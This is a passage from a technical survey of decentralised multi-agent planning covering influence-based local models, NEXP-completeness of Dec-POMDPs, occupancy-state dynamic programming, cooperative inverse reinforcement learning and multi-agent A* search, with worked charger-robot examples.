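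The paper's main theorem is that, for any finite horizon and any fixed policies of the other agents, the best response in the local model has the same value as the best response in the full model, which includes every agent's history. The proof first shows that, after any local history, the two models give the same joint probabilities for the current and next local state. The agent's reward and observations depend only on these states and its own action, so these also match in the two models. Backward induction from the last step then gives equal values.

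This is a stronger result than merging similar states gives. Merging, the usual way to shrink an MDP, is safe only when the merged states have nearly the same transition probabilities. Here variables can be dropped even if they strongly affect what happens next, because $D$ keeps all the information the agent ever had about them.

### The charger as a local model

In the two-robot example, we model robot 1 and count only its own reward. The modelled factors are robot 1's battery and whether it has just got the slot. Robot 2's battery is non-modelled, and robot 2's action is the influence source. We can use robot 1's past actions and the slot results for $D$. We don't need robot 1's past battery levels, because they add no information about robot 2 once we know those actions and results.

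If robot 2 tries exactly when it is Low, the influence is robot 1's belief that robot 2 is Low, and the probability of getting the resource is 1 minus half that belief. Robot 1 can store this one number instead of $D$.

Suppose the problem has three steps, and robot 2 tries when it is Low at the first two and works at the last. Robot 1 should also work at the last step, for a reward of 3 if it is High and 1 if it is Low. At the second step, robot 1 should work if it is High, for an expected total of $3 + 2 = 5$ over the last two steps. If it is Low, it should try, for an expected total of $1 + 2\rho$, which is 2.75 if it worked at the first step and 3 if it tried and missed.

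At the first step, a Low robot that tries expects

$$0.75 \cdot 5 + 0.25 \cdot 3 = 4.5,$$

compared with $1 + 2.75 = 3.75$ from working. A High robot should work, for $3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.75 = 6.875$. Averaged over its starting battery, robot 1 expects about 5.69. Robot 2's battery never entered the calculation as a state.

If the robots' batteries are correlated at the start, for example because the robots come off the same shift, robot 1's starting battery gives information about the others and has to be included in $D$. Oliehoek and colleagues show that, in general, correlation in the starting distribution can add variables in this way. The agent may need to remember only the first value of such a variable.

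With nine rivals, the natural source is the number of them that try. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest a count variable of this kind for problems where it does not matter which agents act. There are 512 combinations of the rivals' actions but only ten possible counts, and

$$\rho = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{I(k \mid D)}{k+1}.$$

The average count is 4.5 whether the rivals move independently or together. The chance of getting the resource is 0.20 if they move independently and 0.55 if they move together, because the count is distributed differently in the two cases.

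The abstraction is less helpful when the reward is the team's total. Robot 2's individual reward is part of that total and depends on its battery, so robot 1's local model would have to include either the battery or a variable that stands in for robot 2's reward.

### The cost of exact influence

Using the local model still requires computing $I(u \mid D)$, which may involve all the histories that the model leaves out. Oliehoek and colleagues examine how much computation this takes for a Mars rover driving to a goal. A satellite with a limited battery can send the rover a route plan, which makes driving easier. The rover only needs to predict whether the satellite will send a plan, and to do this it only has to remember when a plan arrived, if one has.

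Suppose the rover has 100 possible locations, and the satellite has ten battery levels, two actions and a view of its own battery. By the paper's formulas, after five steps the full best-response model has 6.4 billion states and the local model has 700. But computing the influence requires tracking 32 million combinations of the satellite's battery level and history. That number still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is no longer multiplied by the number of possible rover locations. If the satellite's policy were a finite-state controller with five nodes, there would be only 50 combinations to track.

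In another of their examples, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each needs to predict where the other is. If neither has found the object yet, the first robot has evidence about where the second has been, but how to interpret it depends on where the object and the first robot were at each step. So $D$ has to contain the full history of both positions. For a house with 20 rooms, the local model already has more states after two steps (512 million) than the full model (410 million).

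If we also assume that the object stays still and the robots move without error from known starting points, the local model is 800 times smaller than the full model with the same simplifications. But computing the influence still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The theorem guarantees that the local model is correct, but not that it takes little computation. The local model saves the most computation when a short memory is enough to predict the sources, or when the agent can compute the influence once and reuse it to solve many local problems.

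### How much an approximate influence can cost

Researchers therefore usually train a neural network to predict the influence sources from $D$, using data from a simulation of the full system. The agent then plans with an estimate $\hat I$ instead of the true $I$. Congeduti and colleagues bound the resulting loss for agents that see all their modelled factors. If $V^*$ is the value of the true best response and $\hat V$ is what the agent actually gets with the policy it planned using $\hat I$, then

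$$V^* - \hat V \;\le\; 2H^2\, |R|\, \max_{t,\,D} \big\lVert I(\cdot \mid D) - \hat I(\cdot \mid D) \big\rVert_1,$$

where $|R|$ is the largest absolute reward in one step and the last factor adds up the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities. The proof has two parts. An error in the influence causes at most an equally large error in the local transition probabilities, and a known result for MDPs bounds what wrong transition probabilities can cost.

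The three-step charger problem shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose robot 1 ignores its history and assumes that robot 2 always tries with probability 1/2, so it uses a fixed resource probability of 0.75. After a miss, the true probability that robot 2 tries is 0, so the predictions for trying and not trying are each off by 1/2, for a total error of 1. The bound is $2 \cdot 9 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 = 54$, but no robot can earn more than 9 in three steps.

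The actual loss is zero. Robot 1 estimates that trying at the second step is worth 2.5, when it is really worth 2.75 or 3. All three values exceed the 2 it would get from working, so it makes the same choices as before. Suau and colleagues note more generally that different influences may lead to the same best response.

An error in the resource probability lowers a robot's expected reward when it puts the probability on the wrong side of 1/2. With nine rivals and two steps left, a Low robot that wrongly assumes its rivals are independent works and gets 2, although trying for the resource would have given it an expected reward of 2.1. If it wrongly assumes they move together, it tries for the resource and its expected reward is 1.4, although working would have given it 2.

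Congeduti and colleagues also derive a version of the bound using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence differs only by a constant from cross-entropy, which such networks are usually trained to minimise. But training lowers the average error, while the bound depends on the worst error over all values of $D$. A third version replaces the unknown true influence with observed frequencies. It requires enough samples for every value of $D$, and the number of values can grow exponentially with time. Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that using the worst case may be too conservative and suggest looking for bounds based on averages.

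Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. The three test problems were the rover problem, a network of four intersections and a team of two firefighters. For each, they trained a neural network to predict the influence, solved the resulting local model exactly and tested the policy in the full simulation. The policies generally improved as the neural network's average error fell. In the rover problem, they were close to optimal after about six passes through the training data.

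A larger test by Suau and colleagues is close to the charger example. In a simulated warehouse, 36 robots collect items from shelves, and each robot shares its shelves with its neighbours. One robot has to learn what to do without seeing where the others are, and a neighbour may take an item before the robot reaches it. The network predicts the neighbours' positions from the history of the items and of the learning robot's visits to the shelves. It needs those visits to distinguish items the robot took from items a neighbour took. Suau and colleagues left out the rest of the robot's route, which does not help predict the neighbours' positions and could have introduced misleading correlations.

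The robot trained in the small simulator with predicted influence did as well as one trained in the full simulator, in about a third of the time. It learned a reasonable strategy even when the network predicting the influence was untrained and made items vanish at quite the wrong rate. In a traffic problem with 25 intersections, an agent controlling one of them also did as well with a trained predictor as with the full simulator, again in about a third of the time, but it did much worse when the predictor was untrained.

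A simulator's speed can also make up for its errors when an agent plans as it acts. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) combines an exact local simulator with a learned predictor, so the agent can run many more simulations before each decision. According to *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (2022), this improved performance when planning time was limited.

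*Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2026) uses the approach to estimate what another agent believes. In a small grid world, a robot follows an agent with a fixed policy to a destination the robot doesn't know. In preliminary results from five runs, a robot using this method learned faster and earned more reward than one that received the other agent's true current belief but no history. The method assumes that the other agent perceives and acts as the robot does.

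In all these tests, one agent learns or plans while the other agents' policies stay fixed. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) gives every agent its own local simulator and predictor, so that many agents can train in parallel. The agents that each predictor describes are then also changing, so the predictor must be updated as they change.

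## How hard it is to plan for agents with separate information

Finding the best policy for one agent is a single-agent problem if every other agent's policy is fixed. A planner for a whole team has to choose all the policies together, which is much harder, and researchers can use complexity theory to quantify the difference.

### Complexity classes for planning problems

Complexity theorists classify questions with a yes-or-no answer. For planning, the question is whether any policy, or any joint policy, has an expected total reward of at least some number $K$. Finding the best policy is no easier than this, because its value would settle the question for every $K$. Four classes matter here:

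- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description.
- PSPACE contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those it can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. A machine that could guess the proof would need only exponential time, but an ordinary computer may need far longer to find it.

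Each class contains the ones above it. Since P is smaller than EXP, it is also smaller than NEXP. Most theorists believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved it.

| Model with a finite horizon | Complexity | Time needed for exact planning in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | polynomial |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | almost certainly more than polynomial |
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP with at least two agents | NEXP-complete | provably more than polynomial, and probably doubly exponential |

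The first two results are Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's, from 1987. Bernstein and colleagues proved the third in the paper that defined the Dec-POMDP.

All three results assume that the description lists every probability and reward in full tables, and that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without a limit on the horizon, a short description could specify a problem that needs a very long plan, since a horizon of one million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write. Allen (2009) explains in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* that even an MDP could then take exponential time, because the computer may have to do some work for every step. The hardness results hold without this limit, since problems with short horizons are special cases of the general problem.

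The tables of a Dec-POMDP have entries for every joint action, so they grow exponentially with the number of agents, as they do in a joint MDP. The complexity results measure running time relative to the size of these tables, so the difficulty they describe is in addition to this exponential growth.

### Guessing and checking a joint policy

Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP by describing a machine that guesses a joint policy and then checks it. Because the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the number of local histories is at most exponential in the length of the problem description. The machine can therefore write down an action for each history in exponential time.

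To check the policy, the machine treats the team as a single agent that receives the joint observations. It computes the belief over states after every possible sequence of joint observations, then uses these beliefs to compute the expected total reward. There are exponentially many sequences, so this also takes exponential time.

An ordinary computer cannot guess, and trying every joint policy soon becomes impossible. A deterministic policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations. With two observations, an agent faces one such sequence at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and so on, which makes $2^H - 1$ over $H$ steps. In general, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations has

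$$|A|^{\,(|\Omega|^H - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)}$$

policies. Allen counts them for two actions and two observations.

| Horizon | Observation sequences a policy must cover | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.15 billion | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

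The number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents and doubly exponentially with the horizon. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, checking every joint policy for horizon 5 would take 146 years at a billion policies per second. Adding a third agent would multiply the number of joint policies by $2^{31}$, and adding a sixth step instead would multiply it by $2^{64}$.

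A single agent in a POMDP has as many policies as one agent here, but its planner does not have to compare complete policies. The best action after a history depends only on the belief at that point and on what can happen next. The planner can therefore work through the histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

This does not work for two agents. Agent 1 must take the same action whatever agent 2 has observed, so each choice affects many joint histories, and its value depends on what agent 2 does in each of them. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) states more generally that the value of one agent's policy cannot be determined in isolation.

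Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, attribute the jump in complexity to the probable lack of a compact way to represent a policy, since agents have to remember their complete histories. This explains only part of the jump, because a POMDP policy can also be exponentially large when written out. Unlike a planner for a decentralised POMDP, however, a POMDP planner can compute the policy piece by piece.

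### Turning a tiling problem into a team problem

Bernstein and colleagues also showed that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NEXP, by translating tiling, a known NEXP-complete problem, into a planning problem for two agents.

A tiling problem specifies the size of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules for which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. One type, tile 0, must go in one corner. The problem is to decide whether the board can be filled without breaking any rules. This is hard because the board's size is written in binary. Writing 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits, but a 1,024 by 1,024 board has over a million squares.

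The first version of the proof, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000, is the simpler one. Two squares are drawn at random. Agent 1 learns the position of the first and agent 2 the position of the second, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team gets a reward of 0 if the two answers pass these tests, and −1 if they fail any of them:

- If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
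- If the first square is the special corner, its tile must be tile 0.
- If the second square is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the rules must allow the two tiles next to each other.

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can memorise it beforehand and always get a reward of 0. Conversely, if their expected reward is 0, they must pass the tests for every pair of squares, because no reward is positive and every pair can occur. Passing the first test for every pair means that both agents use the same tiling, and passing the other two means that the tiling obeys the rules. So the best expected reward is 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists.

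The state of this Dec-POMDP keeps a running comparison of the two squares' positions, not the positions themselves. A board of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a trillion pairs of squares, and a state for each pair would make the model exponentially larger than the tiling problem it came from. To see how the comparison works, take column numbers 3 and 4, which are 110 and 001 in binary with the lowest digit first. Their pairs of digits are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whenever the second number is one more than the first, the pairs start with any number of (1, 0)s, followed by one (0, 1), and the digits match from then on. The state only has to record how far along this pattern the digits are.

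The state does not need to store the agents' squares, because each agent's policy can depend on its entire local history. Twenty binary digits give over a million possible histories, and a policy that assigns a tile to each one is a complete tiling. A small model can therefore have a solution that encodes an exponentially large object.

### Why the agents must not know each other's squares

A small example shows why the proof needs two agents. Suppose there are two tile types, 0 and 1. The only allowed horizontal pair has 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and any vertical pair is allowed. A 4 by 4 board has no consistent tiling, because a tile in the second column would have to be 1 to fit the first column and 0 to fit the third.

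A controller that knew both squares could still pass every test. It would answer 0 for the first square and 1 for the second if the second was directly to the right of the first, and 0 for both otherwise.

Separate agents cannot do this. If agent 1 has a square in the second column, it has to answer 0 in case agent 2 has the square to its right. If agent 2 has the same square, it has to answer 1 in case agent 1 has the square to its left. But then they give different answers when they both have that square. So they fail for at least one pair of squares in each row, which is at least four of the 256 possible pairs, and their expected reward is at best −1/64. They have the same difficulty as a Low robot in the charger example, which has to act the same way whether or not the other robot is Low.

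### The proof for two agents who jointly see everything

In the 2000 construction, neither agent sees how the two squares are related, so the problem is not a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues got around this by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action. This proved that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete for three or more agents but left the two-agent case open.

The two-agent case is harder because the agents' combined observations must reveal the state. At least one agent would have to see how the squares are related, and it could use this to cheat. The 2002 version of the paper, with Robert Givan as an additional author, solved the problem by asking for the tiles before working out the relation. The process has five phases:

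1. **Select.** For each agent, one digit of its future position is chosen at random, along with its value. The state stores these digits. Each agent sees the stored digit of the other agent's position, but not its own.
2. **Generate.** Each agent learns its position digit by digit. Apart from the stored digits, the state does not keep them.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile, and the state stores both answers.
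4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats its position digit by digit, and the state now compares the two positions. The team loses 1 if an agent gets its stored digit wrong.
5. **Test.** The team loses 1 if the tiles break a rule for the positions that the agents repeated.

For a board of 1,024 by 1,024 this takes 44 steps.

The agents could try to avoid a difficult test by repeating false positions. But an agent does not know which of its 20 digits the state has stored, so any false digit has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one checked. Since no reward is positive, even a small chance of a penalty makes the expected total negative. A team with an expected total of 0 must therefore repeat its positions truthfully.

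Each agent also knows one digit of the other's position. If that digit differs from its own, it knows the squares are different. If the digits match, the squares might be the same, so it must give the answer the other agent would give for that square. The answers in these cases define a single tiling. Any two neighbouring squares share at least one digit, since they are in the same row or column, so the test can catch any pair of neighbours that breaks a rule.

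Allen (2015) explains in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that this proof works because the process keeps the model small by revealing positions digit by digit, each agent knows only one position when it answers, and the echo phase detects false reports from the agents.

Theorists already knew that separating two provers can have a large effect. In the conversations described in the section on joint MDPs, one all-powerful prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two provers who cannot communicate extend this to all of NEXP. The verifier can put all its questions to one prover, then pick one question at random and check the answer with the other prover. The second prover hears only that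 question, so it cannot adapt its answer to what the first has said. More provers do not extend this beyond NEXP, just as more agents do not move a Dec-POMDP beyond it.

### The second agent makes the difference

The complexity rises from PSPACE to NEXP when a second agent with its own observations joins the first. It stays at NEXP for any larger number of agents, although the tables keep growing. The added hardness therefore comes from the agents' separate information rather than from their number. If the agents could share all their observations without penalty, the team would be equivalent to a single agent and the added hardness would disappear.

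Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already found in 1982 that a simple decentralised decision problem is NP-complete even for two decision makers. NP, the polynomial-time counterpart of NEXP, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.

Letting agents communicate at a cost does not remove the difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding direct or indirect communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems they studied. The planner also has to decide when each message is worth its cost.

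Planning is harder still if the robots belong to two competing teams. Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked in *Competition Adds Complexity* whether one team can guarantee itself a positive expected reward whatever the other does. This question is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems that a NEXP machine can solve if it can also get the answer to any question in NP in a single step. Their proof needs at least two agents on each team. Allen found the same complexity for teams of any size when the first team only has to do well in cases where the second team also expects a positive reward.

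The Dec-POMDP therefore still grows exponentially, because it has the same joint states and joint actions as the joint MDP. It also adds observations and a harder optimisation problem. Its advantage is that it drops the joint MDP's assumption that someone sees everything.

### The sense in which decentralisation scales

Some researchers nevertheless present Dec-POMDPs as a way to handle large systems. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* states that Dec-POMDPs address the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth of joint states, actions and observations, by decentralising control. This would contradict the complexity results if it were a claim about optimal planning, but the paper acknowledges that exact methods only work on small problems and that learning methods give up guarantees of optimality to handle larger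 ones.

Decentralised control lets each agent use a smaller policy. Suppose a maintenance system has 20 components with five possible actions each. A neural network that scores every joint action needs $5^{20}$ outputs, or about 95 trillion, while 20 separate policies with five outputs each need 100 in total. Each policy also takes only one agent's history as input, so its input need not grow with the system.

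The saving in outputs does not require separate information. One method in the paper uses all the information but still chooses each component's action separately. Its input still grows with the number of components, which local policies avoid.

Small policies make it possible to train a large team, but not to know how close the result is to optimal. According to the paper, earlier studies had tested such methods on systems with up to 100 components but compared them only with rules of thumb. Its own experiments use at most four components, so that a standard POMDP solver can compute a nearly optimal policy for a central controller.

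In a system that fails as soon as one of its four components fails, the decentralised learning methods did 0.3 per cent worse than the controller on average. In a system that works as long as any one component works, they did 10.3 per cent worse on average, and the best of them did 6.3 per cent worse. The controller sees every agent's observations, so these gaps reflect both the effect of separate information and the shortcomings of the learning algorithms, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

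### Approximate plans and endless problems

In practice, a near-optimal joint policy would often be good enough, and the tiling proof does not rule out finding one quickly. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024, two agents who memorise a tiling with a single bad pair of neighbours would fail for one pair of squares in about a trillion, so their expected reward would be almost 0.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that accepting an approximate solution does not avoid this difficulty. They modelled agents as provers who cannot communicate with one another and who try to convince a verifier that the answer to a problem is "yes". If the true answer is "yes", honest provers almost always succeed, and if it is "no", no provers have more than a tiny chance of doing so. Even a rough estimate of the best possible success rate would therefore reveal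 the answer. According to Allen's summary of the result for Dec-POMDPs, finding a joint policy guaranteed to be within a given margin of the optimum is also NEXP-complete.

Approximation is hard for a single agent too. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers policies that use only the latest observation. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy of this kind that is at least as good as the average one. This result depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ, whereas P is known to be smaller than NEXP.

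Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several definitions of optimality, meaning that no algorithm can answer the planning question correctly for all of them. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so Bernstein and colleagues concluded that infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are also undecidable. The same is true of Dec-MDPs, because adding a second agent that sees the state but cannot affect anything turns any POMDP into a Dec-MDP.

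With discounting, approximate planning is still possible because distant rewards hardly count. Bernstein and colleagues' policy iteration method gets within any chosen margin of the optimum using finite time and memory. Suppose two charger robots run forever with a discount factor of 0.9 and can earn at most 6 per step. Everything after the first 61 steps is then worth less than 0.1 in total, so a plan that is optimal for 61 steps is within 0.1 of the best endless plan, whatever the robots do afterwards. However, even with two possible observations per step, a policy for 61 steps has to cover about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of observations.

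### Worst cases and typical problems

NEXP-completeness describes how the hardest problems behave as they grow, but does not show that any particular problem is hard. We found the best joint policy for two robots and two steps of the charger example by comparing a handful of rules. The tiling construction is difficult because the agents may have to memorise an arbitrary pattern with a million entries, which the robots in the charger example never have to do. Goldman and Zilberstein identify restricted classes of problems that a planner can solve in polynomial time.

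Still, planning has been roughly as hard in practice as the worst-case results suggest. Seuken and Zilberstein wrote in 2005 that optimal algorithms had "mostly theoretical significance". In 2009, Allen described exact methods as limited to very small problems, typically with two agents and a handful of actions and observations each.

Allen also looked for features that make some Dec-POMDPs easier than others, and developed measures of how much influence each agent has. In his experiments, these measures correlated with the performance of well-known exact methods and helped predict how difficult a problem would be for approximate ones. Problems in the same complexity class can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how the agents affect one another.

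## How optimal joint policies are computed

Comparing complete joint policies one by one is infeasible beyond a few steps. Exact solvers instead build a joint policy piece by piece and discard most of the possibilities early. Backward induction works similarly for an MDP, but it needs a state that contains everything relevant to the rest of the plan. Agents with separate histories share no such state, but the planner who computes their policies in advance has one.

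### A planner that sees nothing

Before the agents start, the planner chooses a decision rule for every agent and every step. The rule $\delta_i^t$ gives agent $i$'s action at step $t$ for each local history it might have by then. The planner gets no observations, but it knows the model and the rules it has chosen so far. From these it can compute the probability of each combination of world state and local histories:

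$$\sigma_t(s, h) = \Pr(s, h \mid b_0, \delta^1, \dots, \delta^{t-1}).$$

This distribution is the occupancy state. If the planner now chooses the joint rule $\delta$, the agents with histories $h$ take the joint action $a = \delta(h)$, and the next occupancy state is

$$\sigma_{t+1}(s', hao) = \sum_s \sigma_t(s, h)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, O(o \mid a, s').$$

Write $T(\sigma, \delta)$ for this new occupancy state and $R(\sigma, \delta)$ for the expected immediate reward, $\sum_{s,h} \sigma(s,h) R(s, \delta(h))$. The Bellman equation then holds again:

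$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_\delta \big[ R(\sigma, \delta) + V_{t+1}(T(\sigma, \delta)) \big].$$

The next occupancy state is certain, so there is no sum over observations. The maximum is over rules rather than joint actions, and each rule takes only one agent's history as input.

In the charger example with two robots and three steps, both robots should work at the last step, and a High robot should always work. At each of the first two steps, the planner has to decide which robots try for the slot when they are Low.

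| First step | Best rules for the second step | Team's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Both try when Low | both try when Low | 11.375 |
| Only robot 1 tries when Low | only robot 2 tries when Low | 11.25 |
| Neither tries | only one robot tries when Low | 10.25 |

The first two plans tied at 7.5 over two steps, but they no longer tie because they lead to different occupancy states. If both robots try when Low, the chance that both are Low at the second step is only 1/16, so a collision is unlikely and both should try again. If only robot 1 tries, robot 1 is Low at the second step with probability 1/4 and robot 2 with probability 3/4, so the planner should reserve the slot for robot 2.

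The occupancy state makes dynamic programming possible again, but its size and the number of joint rules grow quickly. At the tenth step of the decentralised tiger problem, each agent has 512 possible observation histories. The occupancy state then has 524,288 entries, one for each combination of the tiger's two possible positions and the two agents' histories. A joint rule assigns one of three actions to each history of each agent, so there are $3^{1024}$ joint rules, or about $10^{488}$.

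Once the rest of the joint policy is fixed, the expected reward is linear in the occupancy state, because it is a sum of probabilities times values. The optimal value is the highest of finitely many such linear functions, as in a POMDP. *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* (Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin) describes an algorithm that uses this property to keep an upper and a lower bound on the value of each occupancy state. The algorithm repeatedly runs through the steps, choosing the rules with the highest value under the upper bound and tightening both bounds. When the bounds meet at the starting distribution, the algorithm has found an optimal joint policy. Stopping when they are at most $\epsilon$ apart gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

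Occupancy states also work when two sides have opposite rewards. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) uses them to recover the Bellman equation for such games, but its method has the same exponential growth with the horizon.

### Planning from what all agents know

Agents often share some information, such as a public announcement or each other's visible actions. In 2013, Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published the common-information approach, which introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only this shared information. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps that agent's private information to an action.

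The coordinator does not have to exist, because its prescriptions depend only on common information. Each agent can therefore compute all of them and follow its own.

The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP. The hidden state consists of the world state and every agent's private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are whatever becomes common knowledge at each step. If the agents never share information, the coordinator is the planner that receives no observations, and its belief is the occupancy state. If they share everything immediately, no agent has private information, so the prescriptions are just actions and the problem is a multiagent POMDP.

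If every agent learns the others' actions and observations one step late, its only private information is its latest observation, so the number of prescriptions no longer grows with time. But a standard problem with two Mars rovers, each with six actions and eight observations, still has $6^{16}$ joint prescriptions at every step, or about 2.8 trillion.

The common-information approach works best when agents have little private information. Sinha and colleagues point out that agents do not always have common information to exploit, and that published results for the approach cover only small Dec-POMDPs with short horizons.

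### When only the human knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a problem of this kind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a model of a robot that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The robot and the person get the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions.

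The human's private information is therefore just $\theta$, which never changes, and the robot has none. The coordinator gives the human a rule $\delta$ from values of $\theta$ to actions, and gives the robot an action. It then sees what the human does and updates its belief about $\theta$:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a_{\text{human}}].$$

This is also the robot's belief, because the robot knows everything the coordinator knows. The two-agent problem therefore becomes a POMDP whose states are pairs of a world state and a value of $\theta$. Neither agent needs to remember a growing history.

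For example, a person wants tea or coffee with equal probability, and a robot will make one drink at the second step. The right drink gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. At the first step, the person can do nothing or point at a tin, which reduces the reward by 1. If the person never points, the robot has to guess and the expected reward is 5. Pointing at the right tin every time gives 9. The best rule gives an expected reward of 9.5: the person points only when the drink should be coffee, and the robot takes inaction to mean tea.

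The reduction assumes that the robot knows which rule the person follows. In the example, a person who wanted coffee but had never agreed to this convention would get tea.

The POMDP has few states but may have many actions. With $|\Theta|$ possible parameter values, the human has $|A_{\text{human}}|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules. Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that the planner can avoid listing them all. The human knows everything relevant, so the planner can work out the human's best action separately for each $\theta$.

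### Searching through partial policies

Most Dec-POMDPs do not reduce to a small POMDP. Another way to solve them is multi-agent A\*, which Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005. It adapts A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to search through partial joint policies, which specify actions only for the first few steps.

For each partial policy, the algorithm computes an upper bound on the value of every complete policy that begins that way. It always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. When a complete policy reaches the top of the list, its value is at least as high as every remaining bound, so it must be optimal.

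In the three-step charger problem, the upper bound is the expected reward from the first step plus the reward a controller who sees both batteries could get afterwards.

| First step | Reward at that step | Bound on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try when Low | 3 | 8.44 | 11.44 |
| Only robot 1 tries when Low | 3.5 | 7.81 | 11.31 |
| Neither tries | 4 | 6.44 | 10.44 |

The algorithm extends the first row and finds a complete policy worth 11.375. This is more than the bounds in the other two rows, so the algorithm can discard those rows without considering their second-step rules. The bounds are even lower for rules that make a High robot try.

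Upper bounds come from giving the agents more information than they really have. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works. The original problem is equivalent to one in which each agent's action can depend on every agent's observations, but must be the same whenever that agent's own observations are the same. Dropping some of these requirements cannot lower the maximum, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the original one.

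If agents learn each other's observations one step late, the requirements apply only to joint histories that differ in the others' latest observations. If they pool everything at once, no requirements remain, and a controller who sees the state has even more information. This explains the order of upper bounds from the section on joint MDPs, which Oliehoek and colleagues proved:

$$V^* \le V_{\text{one-step delay}} \le V_{\text{pooled}} \le V_{\text{fully observed}}.$$

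In the three-step charger problem, these values are 11.375, 11.375, 11.69 and 11.69. Learning the other robot's situation one step late does not increase the value here, so the one-step-delay bound is exact.

Tighter bounds let the algorithm discard more policies but take longer to compute. The pooled bound can be very loose. Al-Husseini and colleagues found that the bound is about four times the optimal value over ten steps of the tiger problem.

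Koops and colleagues therefore use a bound that assumes the agents share much less information. The agents reveal their observations to each other only once, at an early step, and share nothing after that. Computing this bound means solving smaller Dec-POMDPs, which the algorithm does by calling itself. It can stop such a calculation early and use the highest bound still on the list, which is a valid upper bound for the smaller problem.

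### Fewer histories and smaller steps

Even with good bounds, the search tree can have far too many branches. The original algorithm extends a partial policy by choosing an action for every history of every agent at the next step. In the tiger problem, this gives 9 possibilities at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. Koops notes in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (2024) that the running time is always doubly exponential in the horizon.

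The algorithm by Koops and colleagues instead chooses an action for one agent and one history at a time. Each partial policy in the tiger problem then has at most three extensions. The search tree becomes exponentially deep, but the algorithm can abandon a bad choice before assigning the remaining actions for that time step.

Lossless clustering reduces the number of histories that need separate decisions. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, group an agent's histories when treating them alike cannot lower the team's best value. Two histories can be grouped if they give the agent the same belief about the world state and the other agents' histories. For example, if both agents in the tiger problem have only listened so far, the order of the sounds doesn't matter. After three rounds of listening,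 an agent has eight possible histories but needs only four groups, one for each number of sounds heard from the left.

Koops and colleagues' solver took 2 seconds for eight steps of the tiger problem when it used clustering, but ran out of memory at seven steps without it.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

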